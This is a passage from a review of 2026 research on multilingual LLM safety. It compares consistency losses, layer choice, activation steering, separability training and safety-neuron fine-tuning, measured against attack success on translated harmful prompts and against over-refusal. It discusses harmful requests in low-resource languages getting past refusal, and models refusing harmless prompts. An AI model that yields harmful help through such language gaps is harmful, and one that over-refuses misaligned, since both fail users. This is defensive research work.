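| Autoencoder in place of W | 83.2 | 47.4 |
| Cosine similarity in place of singular values | 98.1 | 45.9 |
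| Translations from NLLB, an open model | 96.8 | 47.8 |
| Corrupted translations | 96.6 | 45.8 |

The cosine version penalises the angle between the vectors for every pair of languages, so it penalises opposite vectors. It made the model slightly safer but lowered its multilingual knowledge score by more than nine points. Removing the projection had a similar effect. Forcing whole hidden states to match evidently destroys information that the model needs in other languages, and the standard version works better because it constrains them less.

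Translation quality made no difference to safety, but it did affect how much multilingual knowledge the model lost. The loss was about three times as large with translations from NLLB as with those from GPT-4o. This weakens the case for the method in the languages that need it most, because good translations are hardest to get in those languages.

Developers may be able to avoid some of the damage by giving the consistency loss less weight. Safety peaked when this weight, λ, was about 0.8. Multilingual knowledge was higher than in the original model when λ was 0.2 to 0.4, but it declined when λ was 0.8 or above.

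### Which layer to train

The main experiments apply the loss at the final layer. To test this choice, Bu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the loss at different depths. Applying it at deeper layers made the model safer and its answers agree more across languages, until both measures levelled off at a high value in the last few layers. English MMLU scores stayed stable throughout. Multilingual knowledge improved when the loss acted on middle-to-late layers but dropped when it acted on the final one. The final layer therefore gives the most safety, while a middle layer better balances safety and multilingual ability.

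Yang and colleagues found that the middle layers also worked best for safety. In their test on Llama, using the final layer was worse than having no classifier. The two experiments use a layer for different purposes, so the two results need not conflict.

LASA's classifier reads hidden states without changing them, so it can work only at layers where harmful prompts in different languages already have similar hidden states. This rules out the final layer. The consistency loss changes the weights to make those states similar, so it can be applied at a layer where they start far apart.

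The choice of languages adds to the difference. LASA's classifier had to recognise harm in Swahili and Bengali without training on either. In the other study, training included prompts in all ten languages of the main safety test. A method that trains on Swahili prompts at a given layer doesn't need that layer to generalise to Swahili.

LASA also differs in giving the model its warning as text, so its classifier's layer doesn't need to be near the output. The consistency loss adds nothing when the model runs, so it can change the answer only through the hidden states. At the final layer, these directly determine the first word of the answer. If the loss is applied at a middle layer instead, the remaining layers can still turn similar states into different answers.

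Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide a third comparison, on tasks unrelated to safety. They also train translations to have similar hidden states, but their loss pushes unrelated sentences apart at the same time:

L_align = −log [ exp(sim(h_s, h_t)) / Σ_v exp(sim(h_s, h_v)) ]

Here h_s and h_t are the average hidden states of a sentence and its translation, sim is their cosine similarity, and v runs over all the candidate translations in the batch. This loss would be high if every sentence had the same hidden state, so it prevents the collapse that the consistency loss allows.

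One of their tasks was slot filling, or picking out details such as the time in a request to set an alarm. They trained Llama 3 8B on the task in five languages and tested it in 15 others, where it averaged 60.2 out of 100 without the alignment loss. Applying the loss at layer 8 of 32 lowered the average to 58.0, while applying it at layer 16 raised it to 61.7 and at layer 32 to 62.0. The final layer did marginally better than the middle one, but its gains varied more across languages. In machine translation, the middle layer did slightly better on average, and its gains varied less.

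Liu and Niehues then checked how well each version matched sentences with their translations at every layer. Training at the middle layer improved matching there and in several earlier layers, while training at the final layer improved it mostly at that layer. If safety training works the same way, a consistency loss at the final layer may make answers more alike across languages without giving the model a more widely shared representation of harm.

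| | Yang and colleagues | Bu and colleagues | Liu and Niehues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Use of the layer | Train a classifier on fixed hidden states | Pull translations together | Pull translations together and push other sentences apart |
| Test languages with training prompts | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 15, in alignment training only (slot filling) |
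| Best layer for the main goal | Middle | Final | Middle and final about equal |
| Effect on other languages' abilities | Not reported by layer | Middle-to-late better than final | Middle more even across languages |

The evidence favours a middle layer for methods that read hidden states to cover new languages. When a method retrains the model on prompts in every target language, using the final layer produces more refusals but makes the model somewhat worse at using those languages. This comparison can't show which layer would be best for the consistency loss in a language left out of training. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the layer study without Swahili in the translated prompts, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless Swahili requests.

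## Separating harm more clearly, or acting on what is already separated

The reason refusal fails in a language determines whether to change the model's representations, as the consistency loss does, or make better use of them, as LASA does. Two papers from 2026 give different explanations. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, harmful prompts in low-resource languages lie too close to harmless ones in the model's hidden states. Aziz and colleagues argue that the two groups are often far enough apart, but that the model doesn't act on the difference.

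In a variation on the invented Swahili example, languages A and B have the same average scores, 2 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, but the scores vary much more in language B. In both languages, the model refuses prompts that score above 2.5.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmful prompts answered, threshold 2.5 | 99% | 69% |
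| Harmful prompts answered, threshold 1.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Harmless prompts refused, threshold 1.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 almost solves the problem in language A, even though language A looks more dangerous at first. In language B, the same change still leaves the model wrong about nearly a third of the prompts in each group, so the model needs to separate the groups better instead.

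### SMO: widening the margin

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* finds that harmful prompts in low-resource languages lie closer to the region that harmless prompts occupy than harmful prompts in English do. The paper calls this difference in distance the spatial margin gap and reports that the gap correlates strongly with attack success.

The paper's training method, SMO (Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization), uses the gap for each example as its training signal, with English as the anchor language. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SMO cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero. The models kept strong general performance across languages.

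SMO resembles MPO but uses distances between prompts instead of the probabilities of answers. MPO did about as well with a single fixed target as with a separate English target for each example. Testing SMO with a single fixed target would show whether it needs the English margin for each example.

Neither the correlation nor the training results show which explanation is right. The two averages are equally far apart in languages A and B, so distance alone can't show whether a language needs a lower threshold or better separation. Training that pushes harmful prompts away from harmless ones would also tend to push them past the refusal threshold, so it could work in either language.

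### A direction that still separates harmful prompts

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They computed one harmfulness direction v from ten high-resource languages together, using the same difference of averages as the refusal direction, and scaled it to length 1. A prompt's harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

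s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They chose the layer where removing v reduced refusal most in the high-resource languages. This was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing v at these layers cut refusal of harmful prompts to almost nothing in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal as well as indicating harm.

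They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance (0.5) in all of them, including some in which the model refused few harmful prompts. But the signal was weaker in low-resource languages, so restoring refusals there required adding more of v.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Aziz and colleagues wrote that the direction separates low-resource prompts "nearly as well as high-resource ones". In the revised abstract, they conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The evidence supports this weaker claim better, because an AUC of 0.85 means that even the best threshold misjudges about 23% of each group if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

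### Steering only the prompts that look harmful

Aziz and colleagues strengthen the weak signal while the model runs. To limit over-refusal, they first classify each prompt and then steer it accordingly:

1. They describe the prompt by its position along ten directions, which they derive from the ten high-resource languages.
2. A simple classifier turns these ten numbers into a harm score. The researchers set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
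3. If the score is above the threshold, they add the harmfulness direction to the hidden state: h′ = h + λv.
4. Otherwise, they remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along that direction: h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The strength λ is the upper quartile of the harmful prompts' scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless prompts' scores, both taken from the high-resource languages. This is enough to move a harmful prompt with a weak score into the range where the model normally refuses.

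The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The middle columns show a version that used no examples in the target language.

| Model | No steering: harmful | No steering: harmless | High-resource data only: harmful | High-resource data only: harmless | With 64 target-language examples: harmful | With 64 target-language examples: harmless |
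|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 13.5 | 55.1 | 16.4 | 62.7 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 10.1 | 84.3 | 8.7 | 90.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 5.9 | 24.3 | 5.2 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

With the target-language examples, conditional steering raised refusal of harmful prompts by 23 percentage points on average and over-refusal by about 3. Two earlier steering methods did worse with the same data. One of them, AdaSteer, made the models refuse 53% of harmless prompts. In Yoruba, conditional steering reduced Gemma's over-refusal from 30% to 26%, probably because it removes the harmfulness direction from prompts that the classifier labels harmless.

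If the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the same step removes the signal that might have led the model to refuse. This probably explains why Llama became less safe when the threshold came only from high-resource languages.

A developer may not need examples in every language. In Gemma, a classifier trained on examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others. Its average F1, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the others. Llama's classifier transferred much less well, scoring 0.804 in the language it was trained on and 0.628 in the others.

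The harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones, so over-refusal could be higher in ordinary use than in these tests. The researchers also checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge model tended to overcount refusals.

The evidence that steering preserves general ability is weak. Scores on Global MMLU hardly changed, but the models started at only 23% to 35% in the four low-resource languages tested. Guessing would give about 25% on a test with four options, so scores had little room to fall.

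### When steering fails to produce a refusal

The steered models still failed to refuse some harmful prompts, either because the classifier missed them or because adding the direction didn't lead to a refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes.

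Qwen in Amharic is the clearest case. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and not refused, so better detection could not have prevented these failures.

The researchers found the same problem with IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. They steered every prompt, which shows what a perfect classifier would achieve on harmful requests:

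| Model | Refused without steering (%) | Refused when classified as harmful and steered (%) | Refused when every prompt is steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2 | 60.4 | 62.4 |

Steering helped a great deal, but more than a third of the prompts still got no refusal from Llama. A model can therefore fail to refuse even when its harm score is artificially high. A different strength, layer or direction might recover some of these refusals.

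Some of these answers may not be harmful, because the judge counted irrelevant and garbled text as a failure to refuse. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, classes such answers separately, as deflections. It found that switching from English to an African language mainly increased deflections, while attack success rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others. Deflections were much more common in Amharic than in Hausa, which has a similar level of resources. Some of Qwen's failures in Amharic may therefore be due to its poor command of the language.

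### LSR-Anchoring: raising every prompt to a minimum score

Faruna applies the English refusal direction without any examples in the target language. The method, Latent Space Refusal Anchoring (LSR-Anchoring), computes the direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. It then raises the hidden state at one layer to a minimum position α along that direction:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) · v

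If a prompt's score is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method raises it to exactly α, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

Raising every score below α to α removes the difference in score between harmful and harmless prompts that start below it. In language A from the invented example, setting α to 3 would raise nearly every prompt's score to 3, and the model would refuse all of those prompts. Setting α below 2.5 would produce no new refusals. Real models can also use other parts of the hidden state to distinguish prompts, so some values of α may still work.

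Faruna chose layer 12 for Llama-3-8B after pilot tests, because it gave the clearest increase in refusals with the least effect on harmless prompts. The results for Qwen2.5-7B come from layer 26, much closer to the output. The tests used 100 harmful prompts per language, except for 90 in Igala, and 50 harmless ones. At the highest strength tested, α = 70, refusal rates in Qwen were:

| Language | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, after (%) | Harmless, after (%) |
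|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The method worked fairly well in Igala and Igbo, but in Hausa the steered model refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. At the weakest strength, α = 10, it refused no more than 4% of harmless prompts in any language, so most of the over-refusal in Hausa came from stronger steering. Mistral-7B gave the best result. Its refusals of harmful Igala prompts rose by 75 percentage points, and it refused 6% of harmless prompts.

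The largest gains were in Llama-3.1-70B, where refusal of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. But Faruna did not measure over-refusal in this model. This omission is serious because Llama-3-8B refused between 96% and 100% of harmless prompts after the same kind of steering.

Faruna argues that the larger model kept its abilities because steering changed its predicted next words very little. The study measures this change with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The study's upper limit is 2.5, but the reported values for the larger model are between 2.58 and 3.53.

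The figures for Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent, because in four of the six languages the starting refusal rate and the reported increase add up to more than 100%. In Igbo, for example, the model starts at 30% and reportedly gains 80 points. The size of the improvement is therefore unclear, although the severe over-refusal is not in doubt.

To reduce over-refusal, Faruna replaced the direction with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many specific features. Refusals of harmful prompts in Llama-3-8B then rose by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala and 53 in Hausa, but by only 6 in Yoruba. The feature changed the model's predictions much less than the direction had. The study did not count refusals of harmless prompts for this version either, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal fell.

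Many of the smaller models' apparent refusals were also not genuine. One person checked 128 answers and found that most of those from the 7B and 8B models expressed uncertainty about the language instead of objecting to the request. For the 70B model, the reviewer judged 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine.

Steering made refusal worse in Arabic, and Faruna concludes that the model's representation of safety in Arabic is too different from the one in English. However, the refusal rate measured for Qwen in Arabic before steering was only 11%, while Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 82.5% of harmful Arabic prompts. Part of this gap could come from different prompts or from a failure to recognise refusals written in Arabic, which makes the result weak evidence about how the model represents harm.

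### The choice of harmless prompts

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* challenges the claim that harm remains well separated in low-resource languages. Separation in these languages was much poorer when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. By the same calculation as before, even the best threshold for Qwen would misclassify about 29% of both harmful and harmless prompts in Swahili and about 46% in Amharic, so changing the threshold would hardly help in Amharic.

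Look-alike prompts had a similar effect on Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for many languages. Its AUC fell from 0.983 to 0.767 in Swahili and from 0.912 to 0.547 in Amharic.

Poor translation is an alternative explanation. To test this, the researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation scores, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

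This makes poor translation less likely as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. Whether a look-alike prompt reads as harmless often depends on one or two words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. A translation can lose the distinction between harmful and harmless while still matching most of the original text. The harder test also used harmful prompts from a different dataset, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

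The way models split text into tokens may also contribute. Qwen needs about eight tokens for each English word's worth of Telugu, but only about one for Mandarin. Languages that need more tokens tended to show larger drops, although Hindi was an exception. Nine languages were too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training data.

Finally, the classifier learned only from English hidden states, so a low score for Swahili could mean either that the model represents harm poorly in Swahili or that it represents harm along a different direction than in English.

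### Evidence that both explanations hold

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, helped distinguish these possibilities by training separate classifiers in 18 languages. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure, then tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, classifiers could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, with AUCs of at least 0.85. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts. This is consistent with Qwen having information about harm but not using it to refuse.

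In Yoruba and Zulu, by contrast, the classifiers' scores fell towards chance in the late layers of all three models. In Guaraní, an Indigenous language of South America, harmful and harmless prompts formed almost no distinct groups at any layer. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal is usually too weak to trigger refusal in languages with moderately few resources, and that it breaks down in those with the fewest.

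In the lowest-resource languages, the directions that represent harm were nearly at right angles to the English ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a similar result. Literal translations and locally adapted prompts had similar representations within a language, but both were only weakly connected to the English representation of safety. A classifier trained in English could therefore miss information that one trained in the target language would find.

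This would reconcile some of the conflicting results for Swahili, where an English classifier did poorly on look-alike prompts but a Swahili one did reasonably well. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different prompts. A classifier trained on Swahili prompts may also learn which words are common in harmful ones, even if the model itself doesn't connect those words with harm.

The choice of layer could explain part of the disagreement over Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues measured separation in layers 10 to 20, depending on the model, while the worst results in *Minionese* came from late layers. A model might represent harm in the middle layers and lose that information before it begins to answer.

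But Ifebi and colleagues' results don't support a complete split between recognising harm and acting on it. They classified most cases as mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened, and found no case in which a model had a strong harm signal but suppressed the refusal. A classifier with a well-chosen threshold can still detect harm from a weak signal, which is why steering can help even when the representation is damaged.

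### A test that could distinguish the causes

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* proposes adding the English harmfulness direction and checking whether look-alike prompts become easier to separate. The check would have to use later layers or the model's answers, because adding the same vector to every prompt raises all their scores along that direction equally and leaves the AUC unchanged at the layer where it is added.

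A more informative test would apply conditional steering to look-alike prompts written by native speakers. Researchers could run it twice, first with a classifier calibrated in the target language and then with the correct label for each prompt. They would need to count refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts and record irrelevant answers separately.

| With the classifier | With the correct labels | Most likely problem |
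|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Few errors | The refusal threshold is too high for this language |
| Many errors | Few errors | The classifier can't separate the prompts at this layer |
| Many harmful prompts answered | Many harmful prompts answered | Raising the harm score at this layer isn't enough to cause refusal |

If the classifier fails but using the correct labels solves the problem, researchers should try other layers and a classifier trained entirely in the target language. If those fail too, training that separates the groups, such as SMO, would be better than steering.

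Which of the two is needed will probably depend on the model as well as the language. Gemma's weakness in Swahili looks like a threshold problem, since conditional steering raised refusal of harmful prompts from 86% to 97% while the model refused fewer than 4% of harmless ones. Qwen appears to have several problems in Amharic, because it separates look-alike prompts poorly and often doesn't refuse even when steering raises the harm score.

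## Updating only the neurons that languages share for refusal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages can damage its other abilities, as the consistency loss did to Qwen's multilingual knowledge. Five studies from 2026 try to limit the damage by training only a small set of neurons that contribute to refusal, on the theory that English and other languages share some of them. Fei Shen co-wrote all five, so they don't independently confirm one another. Other researchers edit the weights of such neurons by formula, without training.

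### Shared neurons in the attention layers

The first of the five, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), looks for safety neurons in the attention part of each layer. Its neurons are single rows or columns of the attention matrices, not feed-forward units. For each language, the researchers found the neurons in three steps:

1. They switched off one neuron N at a time and measured how far the model's output vector moved, averaged over a set of prompts: I(N) = average of ‖f(x) − f_N(x)‖. Here f(x) is the normal output for prompt x, and f_N(x) is the output with N switched off.
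2. They ranked the neurons in each layer by this score, once using 802 harmful prompts with refusals and once using 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers. They kept the top 3% of each ranking.
3. They removed from the first list every neuron that was also on the second.

A neuron is shared if it remains on the lists for both English and another language. The lists from the second step overlapped by more than 90%, so less than a tenth of the 3% remained. This is consistent with the paper's figure for shared neurons, which is under 0.3% of all neurons.

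Zhang and colleagues then trained all the English safety neurons, not only the shared ones, hoping that harmful prompts in other languages would then activate more of them. They used the 802 harmful English prompts, their refusals, and translations of both, so the method needs translated answers, as MPO does. The paper reports updating 0.51% to 0.57% of each model's parameters. This is several times more than the selection rule should allow, so the paper's description of the rule or its count is probably incomplete.

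The main test used MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.4%, compared with 12.1% after DPO and 5.1% after MPO. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 10.2% to 2.8%, compared with 7.2% after MPO. The largest drop was Llama's in Bengali, from 66% to 6%, though two later papers from the group list 10% for the same method.

### From single neurons to pathways

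Miao and colleagues argue that studying neurons one at a time misses how a refusal develops across layers. In August 2026 they proposed training safety pathways, which are feed-forward neurons linked to one another in adjacent layers. The method has six steps:

1. Score each neuron by its contribution to refusals of 802 harmful prompts. The score combines the neuron's activity with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activity would affect the refusal.
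2. Keep the top 3% in each layer, then remove any neurons that are also in the top 3% for 1,000 harmless prompts.
3. Link two neurons in adjacent layers if they tend to be active on the same harmful prompts, and do so more than on harmless ones.
4. Also link neurons by intervention. Set one neuron's activity to its average on harmless prompts and measure how much each safety neuron in the next layer changes. Keep the link if the change is at least 5% of the second neuron's usual activity and clearly larger than the change caused by intervening on random neurons.
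5. Combine both kinds of link into one set per language. The shared pathways are those that English and another language have in common.
6. Fine-tune only the parameters of the English pathways, using harmful prompts and refusals in English and their translations.

The third step measures joint activity with the phi coefficient:

φ = (p_ij − p_i · p_j) / √( p_i(1 − p_i) · p_j(1 − p_j) )

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of prompts on which each neuron is active, and p_ij is the share on which both are active. The value is 0 if the neurons are independent and 1 if they are always active together.

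Suppose each of two neurons is active on 40% of harmful prompts, and both are active on 30%. Their correlation is then φ = (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24 ≈ 0.58. If each is also active on 40% of harmless prompts, but both on only 20%, φ for harmless prompts is about 0.17. The paper's formula requires the first value to be at least 1.5 higher than the second, a condition almost no pair could meet because φ never exceeds 1. An appendix describes the threshold as a ratio of the two values, which makes more sense. The ratio here is 3.5, so the researchers would keep the pair.

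As in the first study, the researchers trained the full set of English neurons because the shared part is small and doesn't include everything the model uses to refuse in English. In both studies, switching off the chosen neurons made models much less safe, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

### Comparison with random pathways and ordinary fine-tuning

A drop in attack success after training doesn't show that the choice of neurons matters, because the training data alone might have caused it. Miao and colleagues therefore trained random pathways of the same size on the same kind of data. They also tested full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Attack success rates on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages, were:

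| Training | Parameters trained (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.9 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| Random pathways | 0.5–0.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 26.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 1.1–1.2 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| English safety pathways | 0.5–0.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

In Llama, updating random pathways produced 23 of the 27 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from the data, and choosing the right neurons added about four points. LoRA came within one point of the full method on MultiJail and did slightly better on AdvBench-x, another translated set of harmful requests (0.7% versus 0.9%).

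The choice of pathways mattered more in Gemma, where training random ones barely helped. Training only 108 neurons linked by intervention cut Gemma's average from 12.3% to 3.2% in a separate test on fewer languages. But linking the neurons into pathways helped little beyond selecting them, since training all 9,053 English safety neurons gave 2.9% and training only the 3,971 in pathways gave 2.3%. LoRA also matched the pathway method without selecting any neurons.

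Qwen's result looks the most impressive but is hard to explain. Every other version of the training left its rate between 23% and 27%, including training all 7,050 safety neurons (23.7%) and training the 4,773 linked by joint activity (23.5%). Adding about 265 neurons to the second group supposedly cut the rate to 8.3%. The same 8.3% appears in two tables that, according to the paper's list, average over different numbers of languages, so it may not be comparable with the other Qwen results.

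The untrained baseline also changes from table to table. For Llama on MultiJail it is 43.9%, 34.9% or 31.9%. This is partly because the tables cover different sets of languages, but Gemma's rate before training for Bengali alone also differs, at 20.3% in one table and 13.0% in another. Comparisons within a table are safer than comparisons between tables, though even within a table the methods were not always trained with the same settings. For example, full fine-tuning used a learning rate two and a half times as high as the pathway method and ran for five passes through the data instead of three.

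### Transfer to languages left out of training

To test whether the training transfers to other languages, Miao and colleagues trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out all prompts and answers in one language: Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali. They chose the neurons using English data, so the omitted language didn't affect that choice either. Average attack success on MultiJail in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

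Gemma was fairly safe in these languages before training, so it had little room to improve. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on Llama. Without any Bengali training data, Llama's Bengali rate on MultiJail fell from a baseline of 66% or 73% (the tables differ) to 15%. Nepali fell from 56% to 14%. These are large gains, although including Bengali in the training reduced the Bengali rate further.

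Miao and colleagues explain the transfer with an approximation. After a small training step, the safety loss in another language changes by about

ΔL_other ≈ −η [ g_other · g_English + α‖g_other‖² ]

where η is the learning rate, each g is the gradient of that language's safety loss on the shared neurons, and α is the weight of the other language's training data. The first term is the benefit from English data, which depends on whether the two languages need similar changes. The second is the benefit from the language's own data.

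For example, suppose g_English is (2, 1). If g_other is (1, 1), the first term is 3, and English training alone lowers the loss in the other language. If g_other is (−1, 1), the first term is −1, and English training alone makes the model less safe in the other language. Adding that language's own data with α = 1 contributes 2, so the total becomes 1 and the loss falls. For English training to transfer, the languages must therefore both share neurons and need compatible changes to them.

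The derivation assumes that neurons outside a language's own safety pathways have almost no effect on its safety loss. This doesn't seem to hold in Llama, where training random pathways produced most of the improvement.

### General ability and over-refusal

The pathway method had little effect on general ability. Llama's scores went from 40.7% to 40.9% on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, and from 51.9% to 51.4% on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. Qwen's scores rose by about one point on MGSM and less than half a point on MMMLU.

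Gemma's MMLU score also changed little when Zhang and colleagues updated only attention neurons, going from 79.0% to 79.4%. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 12.9%, well below chance. A score that low suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers, so full fine-tuning was a weak baseline.

Most methods for tying refusal to shared representations have not been tested on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but Miao and colleagues tested the pathway method on XSTest, an English set of such prompts. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. No model refused more than 0.6% of MMMLU questions.

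This is good evidence against severe over-refusal in English, but not much evidence about over-refusal in Swahili or Nepali. Zhang and colleagues give only individual examples, such as a model still giving a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert.

### Training on English alone, with images

Both studies got their best results with translated refusals, but their results conflict on whether English data alone could be enough. Gemma's MultiJail rate rose from 10.9% to 23.5% when Zhang and colleagues trained its English attention neurons on English data alone, but fell from 12.3% to 3.9% when Miao and colleagues did the same with feed-forward pathways.

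In July 2026, *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested English-only training in vision-language models, which accept images along with text. The researchers first looked for neurons that respond both to harmful images and to harmful text within one language. They then kept those that English shares with at least one of Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish:

S = ⋃ over λ of (M_λ ∩ M_English)

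Here M_λ is the set of neurons that respond to both kinds of harm in language λ. The researchers used data in the other five languages to select the neurons, but not to train them. They trained about 0.03% of each model's parameters.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over ten languages. The first number in each cell is for requests where the harm is mainly in the image, and the second is for those where it is mainly in the text.

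| Training on English data | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 / 29.3 | 23.6 / 16.2 | 30.7 / 19.6 |
| Random neurons | 17.7 / 14.5 | 12.4 / 9.0 | 19.3 / 12.4 |
| LoRA | 11.4 / 10.7 | 11.6 / 6.1 | 14.8 / 8.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.1 / 6.9 | 13.5 / 7.1 | 17.7 / 9.3 |
| Shared neurons | 4.9 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 10.0 / 6.9 |

Training the shared neurons worked best in every comparison. Random neurons still achieved between about half and two thirds of the improvement.

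Four of the ten languages (Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian) were not used to select or train the neurons, but safety transferred to them too. In Llama, their average rate fell from 23.0% to 5.5% for harmful images and from 18.6% to 3.0% for harmful text. Training with the consistency loss on data in six languages left rates of 14.4% and 9.7%. There were exceptions, including Norwegian, where Llama's rate for harmful images rose from 9.5% to 11.1%. None of the four languages is as low-resource as Swahili or Yoruba, so these results don't show that English training is enough for the languages with the largest safety gaps.

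The study shows some transfer to new kinds of image attack. On FigStep, which hides harmful requests by writing them inside images, Qwen's rate fell from 7.2% to 0.6%, though LoRA did almost as well at 0.8%. On SPA-VL, which pairs harmful questions with images, the rate fell from 4.2% to 0.4%, compared with 3.8% after LoRA. The English training examples included images, so these results don't show transfer from text to images.

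Transfer to text-only prompts was less consistent. Qwen's MultiJail rate fell from 8.6% to 2.2% in Chinese but only from 5.7% to 4.8% in Javanese. Shi and colleagues also highlight a rate of zero in Bengali, but the rate before training was only 0.3%, or one prompt in 315, so there was almost nothing to improve.

The training raised Gemma's refusals of harmless questions about images from 4 to 20 out of 218, while Qwen's went from 15 to 14. LoRA and full fine-tuning had a similar effect on Gemma's refusals, so the training data probably caused the increase, rather than the choice of neurons. Updating only the shared neurons did help preserve Gemma's mathematics score, which fell by less than a point, compared with nine points or more with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

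### How much the choice of neurons adds

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, trained selected neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B on multilingual data. Together, the studies provide several comparisons of selected and random neurons. The last column gives the drop in attack success from training random neurons as a share of the drop from training selected ones.

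| Neurons trained | Model | Before (%) | Random (%) | Selected (%) | Random as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention neurons, multilingual data | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 63% |
| Attention neurons, multilingual data | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Attention neurons, multilingual data | Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 4% |
| Safety pathways, multilingual data | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 85% |
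| Safety pathways, multilingual data | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 16% |
| Safety pathways, multilingual data | Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 8.3 | 6% |
| Feed-forward neurons, multilingual data (harmful images) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 94% |
| Feed-forward neurons, English data (harmful images) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 55% |

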